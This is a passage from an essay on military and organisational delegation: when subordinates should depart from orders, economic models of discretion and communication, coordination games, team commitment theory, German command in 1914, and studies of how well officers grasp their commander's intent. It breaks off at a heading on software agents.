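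Markham hesitated, and Tryon signalled to ask what he was waiting for (*The Recent Naval Disaster* gives the signal as "What are you doing?"). Markham then obeyed. In Williams's account, Markham greatly admired Tryon, whose plans often became clear only later, and none of the other nine captains had objected. Markham thought Tryon would take the *Victoria* round the outside of the *Camperdown*. Instead, the two ships turned into each other, and the *Camperdown*'s ram tore open the *Victoria*, which sank quickly. Tryon and hundreds of his men died.

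There was evidence both that Tryon had a plan behind the order and that the order was a mistake. Captain Noel of the *Temeraire* told the court martial that Tryon's manoeuvres were frequently obscure but never dangerous, according to the Taranaki Herald's *Foundering of H. M. S. Victoria*. This supports Markham's belief in a hidden plan. But *The Naval Disaster*, another report of the hearing, records the captain of the *Phaeton* saying that Tryon had made a similar mistake. Markham also admitted that he had never seen the manoeuvre he imagined Tryon was planning.

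Markham's other evidence was of little help. His admiral would have been impatient with him whether he had a clever plan or had miscounted. The other captains' silence was misleading, because most of them later told the court they had thought the turn dangerous unless the *Victoria* meant to go round the *Camperdown*. Noel had believed the turn impossible, asked the flagship to repeat the signal, and hoped to the last that Markham would disobey.

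Suppose Markham was 90 per cent sure that Tryon had a plan. Suppose also that refusing a sound order would have done 10 units of harm, by spoiling a manoeuvre and angering an admiral, and that refusing a mistaken one would have prevented 1,000, by saving a battleship and its crew. Markham should then have refused whenever the chance of a mistake was above 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent. He put that chance at 10 per cent, so he was wrong to treat 90 per cent as enough to obey, even if he was right to trust Tryon that much.

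Refusing the order was also risky. If Markham had held his course while Tryon's column turned inwards, the two columns would have ended up about 400 yards apart, but nobody knows what would have happened if Tryon had meant to circle round him. Markham would have done better to insist on an explanation before either column turned. The flagship was close enough to signal to, and a delay would have done the fleet very little harm.

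The Australian Naval Institute reports that the court martial reprimanded Markham and cited Tryon's standing instruction, which allowed subordinates to disobey an order that would endanger their ship. Markham had forgotten it. The instruction formally removed most of the blame for refusing, but a public rebuke from the flagship gave him reason to expect blame anyway.

### How much discretion a superior should give

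Before anything goes wrong, the superior also has to choose whether to make the plan binding or let the subordinate adapt it.

Let x be the best position for the company, measured in hundreds of metres along the river. The commander doesn't know x when he gives the order. If the company ends up at a, suppose the loss is (a − x)², which economists call quadratic loss. A position twice as far from the best one is then four times as bad.

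If the commander fixes the position in advance, his best choice is the average value of x. His expected loss is then V, the variance of x, which measures how widely the best position varies.

If he lets the captain choose, the captain's choice can be wrong in two ways. He may have a bias b, a steady preference for something other than what the commander wants, such as being nearer the enemy's guns. He may also misread the situation or his orders by an amount e, which averages zero and has variance s². He therefore chooses a = x + b + e, and the expected loss is the average of (b + e)². Because e averages zero, this comes to b² + s². Discretion is better when

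b² + s² < V.

Suppose the best position typically varies by 500 metres, so V is 25. The captain prefers a position 200 metres closer to the guns than the commander would, and typically misjudges the best position by 300 metres. The loss from discretion is then 4 + 9 = 13, which is less than V, so the commander should let him choose. For a beginner with the same bias who misjudges by 500 metres, the loss would be 4 + 25 = 29, and the commander should fix the position. Halving the first captain's bias would reduce the loss by 3, but halving his misjudgement would reduce it by 6.75, so he needs training in judging positions more than he needs reminding of the commander's aims.

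V also depends on the day. On a day when the enemy column keeps to the road, the best position may vary by only 300 metres, so V is 9 and the captain should stay where his orders put him. On a day when the column leaves the road, the best position could be almost anywhere, and discretion is worth much more. The captain's bias and misreading do the same harm on both days, but a fixed plan does far more harm on the second. This is an argument for the German practice of tying departures from the mission to a fundamental change in the situation.

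### Limits, reports and free choice

A commander can give a subordinate a limited set of permitted actions to choose from, instead of a fixed plan or complete freedom. The economist Bengt Holmström studied this kind of delegation in 1984.

Suppose the best position is equally likely to be anywhere along 1,000 metres of river bank. The captain can identify it perfectly but always wants to be 200 metres farther along. If loss is the square of the distance from the best position, measured in hundreds of metres, fixing his position at the midpoint gives an average loss of 8.3, and letting him choose freely gives a loss of 4. Now suppose the commander lets him choose any position up to the 800-metre mark. The limit makes no difference when the best position is below 600 metres. When it is above 600, the captain stops at 800, the middle of the range from 600 to 1,000. The average loss falls to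 2.9.

Limiting a subordinate to a single unbroken range of actions isn't always best. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) found that a superior should do this when the subordinate's preferences are close enough to the superior's.

The commander could also ask the captain where the best position is and then decide himself. Wouter Dessein compared this with delegation. The captain wants to end up farther along, so he has a reason to exaggerate, and the commander, knowing this, discounts what he hears. In a well-known model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, only vague reports remain believable. On this river bank, the most the captain can credibly say is whether the best position is in the first 100 metres or beyond. The commander would then put him at 50 metres or at 550. If the best position were exactly at 100 metres, the captain would like to be at 300, which is equally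 far from both, so he has no reason to lie about which side of the line it is on. The average loss is 6.1, which is worse than if the captain had chosen for himself.

| Arrangement | Average loss if the captain leans 200 metres | Average loss if he leans 300 metres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed position at the midpoint | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Captain reports, commander decides | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Captain chooses freely | 4.0 | 9.0 |
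| Captain chooses within the best limit | 2.9 | 5.4 |

With a lean of 300 metres, the commander can't believe any report, and letting the subordinate choose freely is worse than ordering a fixed position. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that the superior does better to delegate than to rely on reports unless the conflict of interest is large compared with his own uncertainty. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the superior worse off unless the conflict is extreme, presumably because the subordinate then proposes what he expects to be approved instead of what he knows to be best.

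This is compatible with the case for steps that the commander can reverse, as long as he calls the company back only for serious mistakes, as in Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation. A captain who expects his commander to reverse his decisions over every small difference of opinion will stop deciding for himself.

Dessein's result also depends on the kind of decision. *Accept or Reject* finds that when the superior only has to say yes or no, as with "May I leave the hill?", honest enough advice can lead to the same outcome as delegation. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* adds that a subordinate who will decide alone learns only what he would like to do. If he has to persuade a superior, he may learn more that is useful to both.

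Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, tested some of this in a laboratory. A worker knew which of four situations had occurred, but a manager didn't. In three of them, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, project A paid the manager 120 and the worker 10, project B paid each 80, and project C paid the manager 10 and the worker 120. The manager could choose the project after hearing from the worker, or let the worker choose from projects the manager had approved.

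Managers who delegated set tighter limits when conflict was more likely, as the theory predicts. But many kept the decision for themselves, and the likelihood of conflict had no clear effect on whether they delegated. Keeping the decision worked better than the simplest version of the theory implies, because workers almost always told the truth when both sides wanted the same thing, and lied mainly when they didn't. This is encouraging for a captain who radios his commander, since both want the bridge and the commander therefore has good reason to believe the captain's report of the column.

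### Why close supervision can backfire

These calculations take the captain's knowledge as given. Aghion and Tirole ask how hard he will work to acquire it. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over a decision. A superior who knows little about a matter will usually approve what his subordinate proposes, so the subordinate has real authority without formal authority.

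Let m be the chance that the superior finds the best action himself, and n the chance that the subordinate finds the action he himself prefers. The best action is worth B to the superior, and the subordinate's favourite is worth a share α of that. Before counting anyone's effort, the superior expects

mB + (1 − m)nαB.

If the commander supervises more closely, m rises, but n may fall. If a captain scouts the river and his commander then overrules him, the captain has wasted his afternoon and will scout less next time.

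Suppose B is 10 and α is 0.8. If the commander checks everything, m is 0.5 and his discouraged captain has an n of 0.3, so the commander can expect 5 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 8 = 6.2. If he checks less, m falls to 0.3, but n might rise to 0.7, and he can then expect 3 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 8, or about 6.9. Checking less is therefore better for the commander, provided the captain responds this strongly.

An informed commander will be tempted to overrule his subordinates, whatever he promised. Aghion and Tirole suggest that having too many subordinates can help, because an overloaded superior has no time to interfere. A short deadline has a similar effect, since it leaves him little time to investigate a proposal before approving it. He can also build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters.

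Their model also implies a problem with asking. A subordinate whose aims differ a lot from his superior's may keep quiet about what he knows, because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. A captain who wants to raid the guns, for example, has a reason not to mention that the ford is lightly defended. *Incomplete Contracts and the Internal Organization of Firms* (Aghion, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2013) surveys the evidence on firms and finds that shared preferences, which researchers measure by levels of trust, help to explain how much firms delegate.

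### Who estimates p

All these models treat the captain's decision as a single choice, although he may be able to send scouts and decide again in half an hour. The harm from a mistake, H, ought to include harm to other units that are counting on him, which he may not know about. The models also leave out what he must never do, so he has to rule out forbidden actions before he starts calculating.

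The most serious omission is that the captain estimates p himself. If captains who say they are 85 per cent sure are right only 70 per cent of the time, their departures are worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 on average. They should have stayed, but by their own reckoning each of them was well above the threshold. (Experiments with officers give some idea of how large this gap is.)

Departures can lose on average even if captains as a group are not overconfident. Suppose 100 captains each have a 70 per cent chance of being right. Half of them estimate that chance at 60 per cent and half at 80 per cent, so their average estimate is correct. The first 50 stay on their hills. Only the 50 who overestimate their chance are above the 75 per cent threshold for leaving, and they lose 2 each on average when they leave.

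A commander can allow for this by requiring more confidence than the formula does, though that would also stop some captains who had judged correctly. Or he can make the decision depend less on how sure the captain feels. The German conditions partly do this, because the captain's lieutenant can check as well as he can whether the main column has left the road and whether the commander has answered. A lieutenant who doesn't want to leave the hill is a particularly good person to ask.

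## When others are relying on the plan

A captain can be right about the ford and still harm the battalion by going there. Suppose C Company holds a farm beside the road, below the hill. Its captain has aimed all his machine guns at the road because B Company, on the hill, covers the fields to his left. If B Company leaves for the ford, the enemy can cross those fields and attack the farm from the side. C Company's captain placed his guns sensibly given B Company's orders, and he won't know that B Company has stopped following them.

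### A game for two captains

Suppose each captain has to choose, without hearing from the other, whether to keep to the plan or switch to the ford. If both keep to it, they hold the road and can fall back together, which is worth 2 to each. If both switch, they are strong enough to block the ford, which is worth 4 to each. If they differ, neither place has enough soldiers and each gets 0.

| | C Company keeps to the plan | C Company switches |
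| --- | --- | --- |
| B Company keeps to the plan | 2 each | 0 each |
| B Company switches | 0 each | 4 each |

Let q be the chance that C Company switches. B Company's captain can expect 4q from switching and 2(1 − q) from staying, so switching is better when

4q > 2(1 − q), or q > 1/3.

When a captain's neighbour is relying on the plan, the threshold for departing from it depends on the neighbour, rather than on how sure the captain is about the enemy, as it did when he was acting alone. He could be certain that the column is heading for the ford and still do better to stay.

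A shared purpose raises q, the chance that C Company's captain goes to the ford. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that he sees the column turn. If he knows only that he must hold the farm, the chance that he then decides to go might be 0.3. That makes q 0.24, and B Company should stay. If he has heard the battalion commander explain that the bridge must stay safe, the chance that he decides to go might be 0.9. That makes q 0.72, and switching is worth 2.88 against 0.56 for staying.

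But both captains have to infer the same destination from the purpose. If one goes to the ford to protect the bridge and the other goes to the bridge, they are still apart, even though both had a good reason to abandon the plan.

The threshold also rises if going alone is dangerous. Suppose a company that marches to the ford by itself meets the whole column in the open and loses 4, while the company that stayed gets 0. Switching is now worth 4q − 4(1 − q), and it beats staying only when q is above 0.6.

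### When both have seen the column turn

With q at 0.72, B Company's captain is still above the new threshold. But that figure is based on the assumption that his neighbour will go once he has seen the column and understood what it means. The neighbour runs the same risk, so he will go only if he expects B Company to go. So it may not be enough for both captains to have seen the change.

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* how hard this difficulty can be to remove. In his example, only one of two players learns which of two situations they are in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives the situations probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. Suppose that on 51 days in 100 the column keeps to the road and leaving would be a mistake, and that on the other 49 it turns. Only B Company can see which. When the column turns, B Company's radio automatically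 sends a message to C Company's, which automatically acknowledges it. The first radio acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on until a message is lost, as one in ten is. A company that goes alone still loses 4.

1. C Company's captain has received nothing. The column turns and the first message gets lost on only 4.9 days in 100, so he is probably having one of the 51 ordinary days. He stays.
2. B Company's captain has seen the column turn but has had no reply. Either his message got lost, which has a chance of 0.1, or it arrived and the reply got lost, which has a chance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The first is slightly more likely, at 53 per cent, and in that case his neighbour stays. So q is at most 0.47, which is below 0.6, and he stays too.
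3. C Company's captain has received the message and replied, but has heard nothing since. There is a 53 per cent chance that his reply got lost. B Company's captain is then in the position described in step 2 and stays, so C Company's captain also stays.

The same reasoning applies no matter how many messages arrive. After fifty, both captains know that the column has turned, and each knows that the other knows, but neither moves.

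Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical in his abstract, and real captains would surely set off after three or four messages, if only because nobody reasons through fifty steps. But *Faulty Communication* finds that the result still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. The result depends more on the stakes, because the chain of doubt is dangerous where a company that goes alone has much to lose. In the first version of the game the threshold was 1/3, so B Company's captain would have had enough reason to go if there was a 47 per cent chance that his neighbour had the message and would act on it.

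An agreement made beforehand can break the chain. Suppose the two captains agree in the morning that B Company will send the word "ford" if the column turns, that both companies will then go, and that nobody will reply. B Company's captain knows that his message arrives nine times in ten, so q is 0.9 and he goes. If C Company's captain hears the word, he knows that B Company is going. One message works better than fifty because silence is a reason for doubt only when a reply is due. A green flare that both captains can see would work better still, though the enemy could see it too.

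This can work even if C Company's captain reads the word ten minutes after B Company has left, because the captains don't need to share a belief at the same instant. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) argue in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* that people can act jointly without common belief in the usual sense. They propose a weaker condition, "action-stamped common belief", in which, roughly, each person holds the belief when his turn to act comes.

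A standing rule can coordinate commanders without any message. Prussian officers were supposed to march towards the sound of the guns, so a commander in a hard fight could expect his neighbours to come. At Königgrätz in 1866, as Sonnenberger tells it, Constantin von Alvensleben of the 1st Guards Division advanced without waiting for orders. He brought relief around noon, when the Prussians in one wood were close to defeat. General von Bonin of I Corps had permission to advance on his own but waited for orders, and his leading troops arrived no earlier than half past four. Sonnenberger, who is descended from Alvensleben, notes that his ancestor was also answering a request for help from another division, so the rule was not the only reason he advanced.

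### The duty to tell the others

Cohen and Levesque (1991) asked in *Teamwork* what makes several people's actions a joint activity. Drivers in a convoy are a team, but drivers in ordinary traffic aren't, even though they coordinate by signs and rules. The convoy example appeared a year earlier in *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990), where driver A leads driver B until B knows his way home.

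Suppose A is leading B home by car, and each driver merely intends to do his part as long as the other does. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, his intention is pointless and he may speed away, leaving B puzzled. Once B recognises his own street, he can stop to enjoy the view. Even considerate drivers can get separated. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

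Levesque and his colleagues start from a single person's commitment. He keeps a goal until he believes that he has achieved it, that it is impossible, or that his reason for it has gone. A team can't follow the same rule as if it were one person, because one member may learn something that the others don't know. So the members of a team count on each other for something weaker. At any moment, each member is in one of three positions:

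- he is still pursuing the goal;
- he believes the goal achieved, and is trying to make this mutually believed;
- he believes the goal impossible, and is trying to make that mutually believed.

A member who privately discovers that the goal is out of reach therefore stops pursuing it, but he is then committed to making this known until the whole team believes it. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) states the same requirement for a goal that has become irrelevant. The captain can meet all three cases on the hill. He may find tanks on the crest, see the last truck cross the bridge at three in the afternoon, or watch the column leave for the ford.

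This duty lets the others keep working without constantly checking on him. C Company's captain doesn't look up at the hill every five minutes, because he trusts B Company to tell him if it leaves. B Company's captain has this duty in addition to reporting to the battalion commander. Even if the commander approves, the captain still has to tell his neighbours, because the commander may be too busy to pass the news on. The message should also be different from the report, since a neighbour mainly needs to know what he can no longer count on: "We leave the hill at ten past four. After that, nobody is covering the fields on your left."

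Milind Tambe built teams of simulated helicopter pilots for military training, and *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes how they failed without such a duty. One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, who then planned a needless detour around it. A company commander broke off a fight and flew home alone, leaving his company at its battle position. In another run, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.

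The crashed scout shows a gap in the theory, because it couldn't communicate. Levesque and his colleagues assume that the members can always reach mutual belief eventually, and they set aside cases where communication is impossible. Rubinstein's game suggests that this is a large assumption even when most messages get through. Levesque and his colleagues do mention that an agreement can have an expiry date. If the two captains have agreed that B Company will hold the hill until four unless it sends word that it is staying longer, and no word has come by then, C Company's captain knows that B Company is no longer committed to holding it.

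Telling the others also has a price. Tambe's program sends a message only if

τ × M > C,

where τ is the chance that some members carry on unaware, M is the cost if they do, and C is the cost of the message. If the chance that C Company fails to notice the move is 0.4, and the result would cost 10, the captain should send any message that costs less than 4. A few words by radio usually cost almost nothing. But if the enemy can locate his radio and shell the column of marching soldiers, the message may cost 6, and he should send a runner instead. He can skip the message altogether if both companies can plainly see each other and the move, since each then knows what the other knows.

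### Adapting to local facts or keeping together

Telling the neighbours about a departure from the plan reduces the harm it does, but some won't hear or understand in time. *Adaptive Organizations* (Dessein and Santos, 2006) models how far people should adapt to what only they can see when communication fails in this way.

An organisation has n tasks. Each has a main action, which should fit local conditions that only the person in charge of it can observe. The people in charge of other tasks take supporting actions, which should fit that main action. Let φ be the importance of fitting local conditions and β the importance of fitting together. Let c be the chance that a colleague understands a message about local conditions, and t the number of tasks each person handles. If losses grow with the square of each mismatch, a person should move from the planned action towards the locally best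 one by a share of

φ / (φ + β(n − t)(1 − c)).

Colleagues who miss the captain's message will act as if he had kept to the plan, so he moves only part of the way towards the position he thinks best. Suppose a battalion has four companies, φ and β are both 1, and the captain sees that his best position is 400 metres from the planned one.

| Arrangement | Share | How far he should move |
| --- | --- | --- |
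| One company per officer, no messages | 0.25 | 100 metres |
| Two companies per officer, no messages | 0.33 | about 130 metres |
| One company per officer, four in five messages understood | 0.63 | 250 metres |
| The same, but fitting together matters twice as much | 0.45 | about 180 metres |
| One company per officer, every message understood | 1 | 400 metres |

A captain who has lost touch with his neighbours should therefore depart from the plan less readily. This is compatible with the German conditions, which let a subordinate depart only when he can't get a decision from his superior. A captain who can't reach his superior has to decide for himself, but he should decide more cautiously if he can't reach his neighbours either. A smashed radio cuts him off from both, so he has to weigh the danger at the ford against what the other companies stand to lose if he disappears.

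Dessein and Santos's main result is that an organisation tends to do better at either of two extremes than in between. It can coordinate in advance by having everyone stick to the plan, which lets people specialise as narrowly as they like and hardly need to talk. Or it can let people adapt and coordinate afterwards, which takes good communication and broad jobs. The table suggests why the middle does worse. With no messages, doubling an officer's command from one company to two raises the share only from a quarter to a third, but doubling it again to all four raises it to 1. A partial reform gives up some of the benefit of specialising and gains little flexibility.

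One example, taken from a management book, is camera design at Kodak. Separate groups worked from one basic design, each designing a different part of the camera at the same time. They made changes, many of them improvements, without telling each other. In the end the parts often didn't fit, and the designers had to start again.

The model suits choices of degree, such as how far along a slope to dig, better than the captain's choice, because going only part of the way to the ford would not help anyone. The model also assumes that everyone wants the same thing. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (2008) instead studies managers who favour their own divisions. When coordination matters more, these managers communicate better with each other but worse with headquarters, so leaving decisions to them can be best even when coordination is extremely important.

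Evidence from one large retailer suggests the opposite. Dessein, Lo and Minami found that more changeable local conditions went with more decentralisation only where the need for coordination was small or moderate, and with more centralisation where it was high. But a retailer's managers can usually reach headquarters, which the captain can't count on doing.

A battalion can give some companies more freedom to adapt than others. Dessein, Galeotti and Santos (2016), in *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus*, conclude that when attention is scarce, an organisation should allow only a few tasks to be adapted and use its communication to coordinate them. A commander with one reliable radio channel could tell B Company that it may move if the enemy does, and tell the other three companies to stay put and listen for B Company on the radio.

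### The German armies in 1914

In August 1914 Germany's generals had learned to act independently, but their campaign needed the armies to move together. The campaign, as Sonnenberger describes it, is a useful test of these ideas. Sonnenberger relies heavily on Holger Herwig's history *The Marne, 1914*.

In the east, a single German army defended East Prussia against two Russian ones, planning to draw them in and beat them one at a time. General Hermann von François, one of its corps commanders, disregarded his orders and attacked at the border instead. His superiors learned of the battle when his artillery asked for more ammunition. He won, and nobody punished him. A few days later the army's commander, Maximilian von Prittwitz, lost his nerve and decided to retreat behind the Vistula. That might have been safer for his own army, but Sonnenberger thinks it would have jeopardised the campaign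 in the west by drawing troops away to protect Berlin. The High Command replaced Prittwitz. In the battle that followed, François used his own judgement and delayed an attack until his superiors had urged him twice, and the Germans still enveloped one of the Russian armies.

In the west, three armies on the German right wing had to wheel through northern France side by side. The chief of the General Staff, the younger Moltke, directed them from Koblenz and then Luxembourg, too far back to control them. At first he left Karl von Bülow of Second Army to coordinate all three, but Bülow failed, and they missed a chance to destroy the battered French Fifth Army. On 27 August Moltke made First Army independent again.

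On 1 and 2 September the High Command received no reports from First or Second Army. On the evening of the 2nd, Moltke changed the plan on the basis of suspicions. Second Army was to envelop the French, and First Army was to follow and guard its flank. Alexander von Kluck, who commanded First Army, had meanwhile decided on his own to turn and attack the flank of the French Fifth Army. He told the High Command and his neighbours on 4 September, and demanded that they keep him informed of their operations.

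In the terms of the two captains' game, both men had switched, but to different new plans, so they still didn't match. Kluck's turn blocked Second Army's advance and exposed the whole German wing to an attack from Paris. Moltke ordered First and Second Armies to halt and Third Army to close a gap near Reims. Third Army's commander had chosen 5 September as a day of rest, and he kept to it even after receiving the order and learning that the gap was growing to 30 kilometres. That day the French attacked from Paris. French and British troops pushed into the gaps between the armies, and on 9 September the Germans decided to retreat.

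How far independent commanders were to blame for this is open to dispute. Critics often single out Kluck's turn, but Sonnenberger replies that a staff exercise under Alfred von Schlieffen had tried the same move successfully in 1905, with Kluck's chief of staff taking part. This is a fair defence of the turn, but it hardly excuses Kluck for telling his neighbours so late. First Army was also exhausted and 140 kilometres from its railhead by late August, so the offensive might have failed even if everyone had kept in touch. The generals' motives are uncertain too. François may have attacked early because he couldn't bear to give up East Prussian soil, and Sonnenberger leaves open how far such commanders acted from ambition and later justified it as professional judgement.

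Prussian generals were no more obedient in the war of 1870. General Karl von Steinmetz of First Army took roads reserved for Second Army and cut that army's main body off from its leading troops. He later tried to protect his independence by hiding the location of his headquarters. The elder Moltke, the younger one's uncle, responded by assigning roads and directions to First and Second Armies himself. Third Army, which was operating apart from them, kept its freedom. When the French retreated and the armies no longer had to move so closely together, he went back to giving all three only general directives.

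## How often subordinates match their superior's intent

A captain who leaves the hill for the ford is guessing that his commander would have sent him there. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, tested how often American officers guess correctly in such situations. By their strictest count, the officers were right about a third of the time.

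### Four battalions and two situation reports

The study involved four active-duty battalions: two of tanks, one of mechanised infantry and one of ground cavalry. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write theirs and brief them back to him. The battalion commanders knew the research was about intent, but the company commanders thought they were practising how to write orders.

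An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something stopped a company from completing its mission, as when the captain finds tanks on the crest, but the company could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company had completed its mission with unexpected ease and had to decide what to do next, as the captain must when darkness comes early and half the battalion still has to cross. In both cases, according to the researchers, the battalion commander's intent statement contained enough information to guide the company commander.

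Each battalion commander said what he would expect his company commanders to do. The company commanders then thought aloud on video about what they would do, and he watched and judged whether their answers matched what he expected. There were 32 episodes, two reports for each of 16 company commanders.

The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 answers (53 per cent) as matches. Shattuck and Woods then removed six of these. In three, the company commander had decided to stay where he was, as his superior expected, but only because he had misread the information. In the other three, the company commander's answer differed substantially from his superior's, but the superior had accepted it because the man was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches (34 per cent).

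### How the company commanders reasoned

The company commanders who matched their superiors' intent began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred specifically to the procedures and the intent statement in the battalion order, and they recognised that they would have to coordinate with neighbouring companies before acting.

The others generally didn't mention the intent statement. A few refused to act until they had more information. Some had information about enemy units but left it out of their assessment of the battle. One decided to move his company to a new position when there was no time, so the enemy would have struck it from the side on the way. Some kept to their assigned mission even when a major event on a neighbouring part of the battlefield endangered the whole battalion's goal.

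In some episodes the two officers also disagreed about what doctrinal terms, such as "delay," meant. Given the same order to delay, a battalion commander might expect a company to fall back before the enemy can pin it down, while the company commander thinks he should hold until the last moment.

Woods and other colleagues had earlier found two kinds of error in nuclear power plants. Some operators kept following the rules by rote when events called for something else. Others tried to adapt but lacked the knowledge or guidance they needed. The company commanders made both kinds of error, so an army that only urges its officers to show more initiative will address at most one of them. Such encouragement might help the officer who stuck to his mission, but not the one who marched into a flank attack, because he was already acting on his own initiative.

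Reading the intent statement may have produced the better answers, but officers who are good at tactics may also be more likely to remember to consult the order. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations because they didn't make some company commanders consult the statement and others ignore it.

The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer were not clearly better at matching their commander's intent. This counts somewhat against the view that officers come to share more implicit intent, the part a superior leaves unsaid, as they serve together. But only a very strong link would show up reliably among 16 officers. Even over 21 months, a company commander and his superior may also have very rarely discussed what to do after a plan failed.

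### How far to trust the 34 per cent

The figure is imprecise because it comes from only 32 episodes. If the episodes were independent, true rates from about 20 to 52 per cent would be reasonably compatible with the result (the 95 per cent confidence interval).

They weren't independent, though. Each company commander answered twice, and each battalion commander supplied the standard for eight episodes. One who wrote a muddled order or held unusual opinions could spoil all eight. Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent episodes the sample is really worth:

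n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of episodes, m is the number in each battalion and ρ measures how alike the results within a battalion are. The study doesn't give ρ, but if it were 0.2, the 32 episodes would be worth 32/2.4, or about 13. The interval would then run from about 15 to 61 per cent.

The result also depends on what counts as a match.

| Answers counted as matches | Number out of 32 | Share |
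| --- | --- | --- |
| All that the battalion commander accepted | 17 | 53 per cent |
| The same, without the three that were right by accident | 14 | 44 per cent |
| The same, without the three that differed in substance | 11 | 34 per cent |

Removing the accidental matches makes sense if the question is whether the company commanders understood their superiors. An officer who stays put because he has misread a report will probably leave at the wrong moment next time. Deciding whether to remove the other three is harder, because the battalion commanders were content with those answers.

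The study also had no comparison group of officers who had seen the order without its intent statement. If a company commander had three sensible choices in each situation, he would give the expected answer a third of the time by picking at random. We therefore can't tell from the 34 per cent whether the statements helped, or by how much.

The 0.34 figure also doesn't measure how often officers do what their superiors want in general, because the researchers chose situations in which the plan had stopped working. In the hundred-hills example, where most captains had sound orders, a captain could satisfy his commander on most days just by obeying. The formula for when a captain should act alone shouldn't use 0.34 either, because it uses the chance that a departure from orders will do good, and a departure can do good even if it isn't the one his commander had in mind.

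### One answer or a range of answers

Keith Stewart raises this last objection in *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* (2009). He thinks the battalion commanders who accepted three answers they had not expected may have seen that those answers fell within their intent. Some of the 15 answers the commanders rejected may have fallen within it too, because they seem to have been comparing courses of action.

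Suppose the battalion commander expects the captain to defend the near bank of the ford, but the captain blocks the track between the ford and the bridge, from a sunken lane the commander has never seen. Both actions keep the enemy off the bridge, so both belong to the set A(bridge) defined earlier, and neither is forbidden. The commander wanted an action from this set, but the experiment tested whether the captain would choose the same one as the commander.

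Shattuck and Woods's advice is closer to Stewart's position than their scoring is. They recommend that an intent statement define a range of acceptable solutions and let the subordinate choose among them.

There is still a case for the stricter standard, because a captain in the sunken lane may get no help from the mortars and the neighbouring companies if they are preparing to support a defence of the near bank. Stewart accepts that close agreement between superior and subordinate makes coordination easier, but worries that it also discourages subordinates from thinking of something better.

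The superior's answer can also be wrong. This experiment checked whether a company commander's answer matched his battalion commander's, so it would have counted a shared mistake as a success and a better plan as a failure. Former battalion commanders with no stake in the outcome watched and commented on the recordings. If they had also rated both commanders' answers without knowing who gave which, their ratings would have shown how often the company commander's answer was better when the two differed.

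In his chapter of Stouffer and Farley's book, Stewart describes a looser test by Geoffrey Hone, Ian Whitworth and Andy Farmilo. A senior commander reads his subordinates' orders and decides whether they use the available forces to best serve his intent. This allows for good solutions he hadn't thought of, although the result still depends on his judgment. The method was untested when Stewart wrote.

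Stewart suspects that the standard in Shattuck and Woods's study reflects an American habit. He borrows David Alberts and Richard Hayes's distinction between "problem solving" orders, which guide a subordinate towards a particular solution, and "problem bounding" orders, which set limits and leave the solution open. Alberts and Hayes associate the first with the U.S. Army and the second with the British.

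Stewart compares three studies of what officers include, or think they should include, in an intent statement. Gary Klein and his colleagues examined 35 statements from American brigade and battalion exercises. Details of the plan took up more than a third of the text, and only eight statements mentioned the higher-level goals that the mission was meant to serve. When researchers asked 76 Australian and 103 British service members what mattered in an intent statement, those goals came third and fourth in importance. A. D. Firth asked 30 British and 30 American army officers whether the task, its purpose or the higher commander's intent was most important to them. Over 80 per cent of the British chose the intent and none chose the task. Among the Americans, 40 per cent chose the intent, and the rest split about evenly between task and purpose.

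The comparison is suggestive at best. The American statements were documents that officers had written, while the British and Australian answers were opinions, and officers don't always write what they say they value. Klein also pointed out that no division or corps took part in the American exercises, which could explain why so few statements mentioned higher goals. Stewart doesn't consider the evidence conclusive, but it fits what Shattuck and Woods noticed about their own four battalions. There, the "method" part of the intent was often very specific. It described one way to reach the end state, so it gave little help to a company commander who couldn't use it.

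### Agreement and confidence

Psychologists call a similar understanding of a task among several people a shared mental model. Subordinates can share one with each other but not with their superior. At the Australian Army's Headline 2000 experiment, Peter Murphy gave a commander and his subordinates one-sentence scenarios and asked them to rank four possible responses by how well each fitted the commander's intent. There were too few officers for a formal analysis. In one scenario, though, three subordinates largely agreed with each other and not with their superior, so they would probably have coordinated very well while doing something he didn't want.

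Andrew Leggatt ran a much larger test during a multinational exercise in which headquarters staff in several countries worked over a computer network. Over four days, more than 100 participants judged whether short statements were true or false in light of the commander's intent, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The commander, an American major-general, had helped word the statements.

According to Stewart in Stouffer and Farley's book, people in the non-English-speaking countries scored lower on the commander's intent than the rest but were just as confident. Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring the overconfidence that could ruin a captain's calculations, because it shows that people can misunderstand a commander without feeling less sure of themselves. They may also have misunderstood the test statements, in which case they understood his intent better than their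 scores suggest. Confidence was still some guide to accuracy, since the most accurate team was also the most confident. Teams that worked closely with the commander were more accurate than teams further from him.

All the teams were about equally good at recognising true statements, but those closest to the commander were better at rejecting false ones. Stewart plausibly suggests that commanders mostly use orders to describe what they want, so subordinates have to learn what they don't want in some other way, such as by working with them. A captain may therefore know that the bridge matters but not realise how much his commander would object to a raid on the guns.

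### Complaints about software agents

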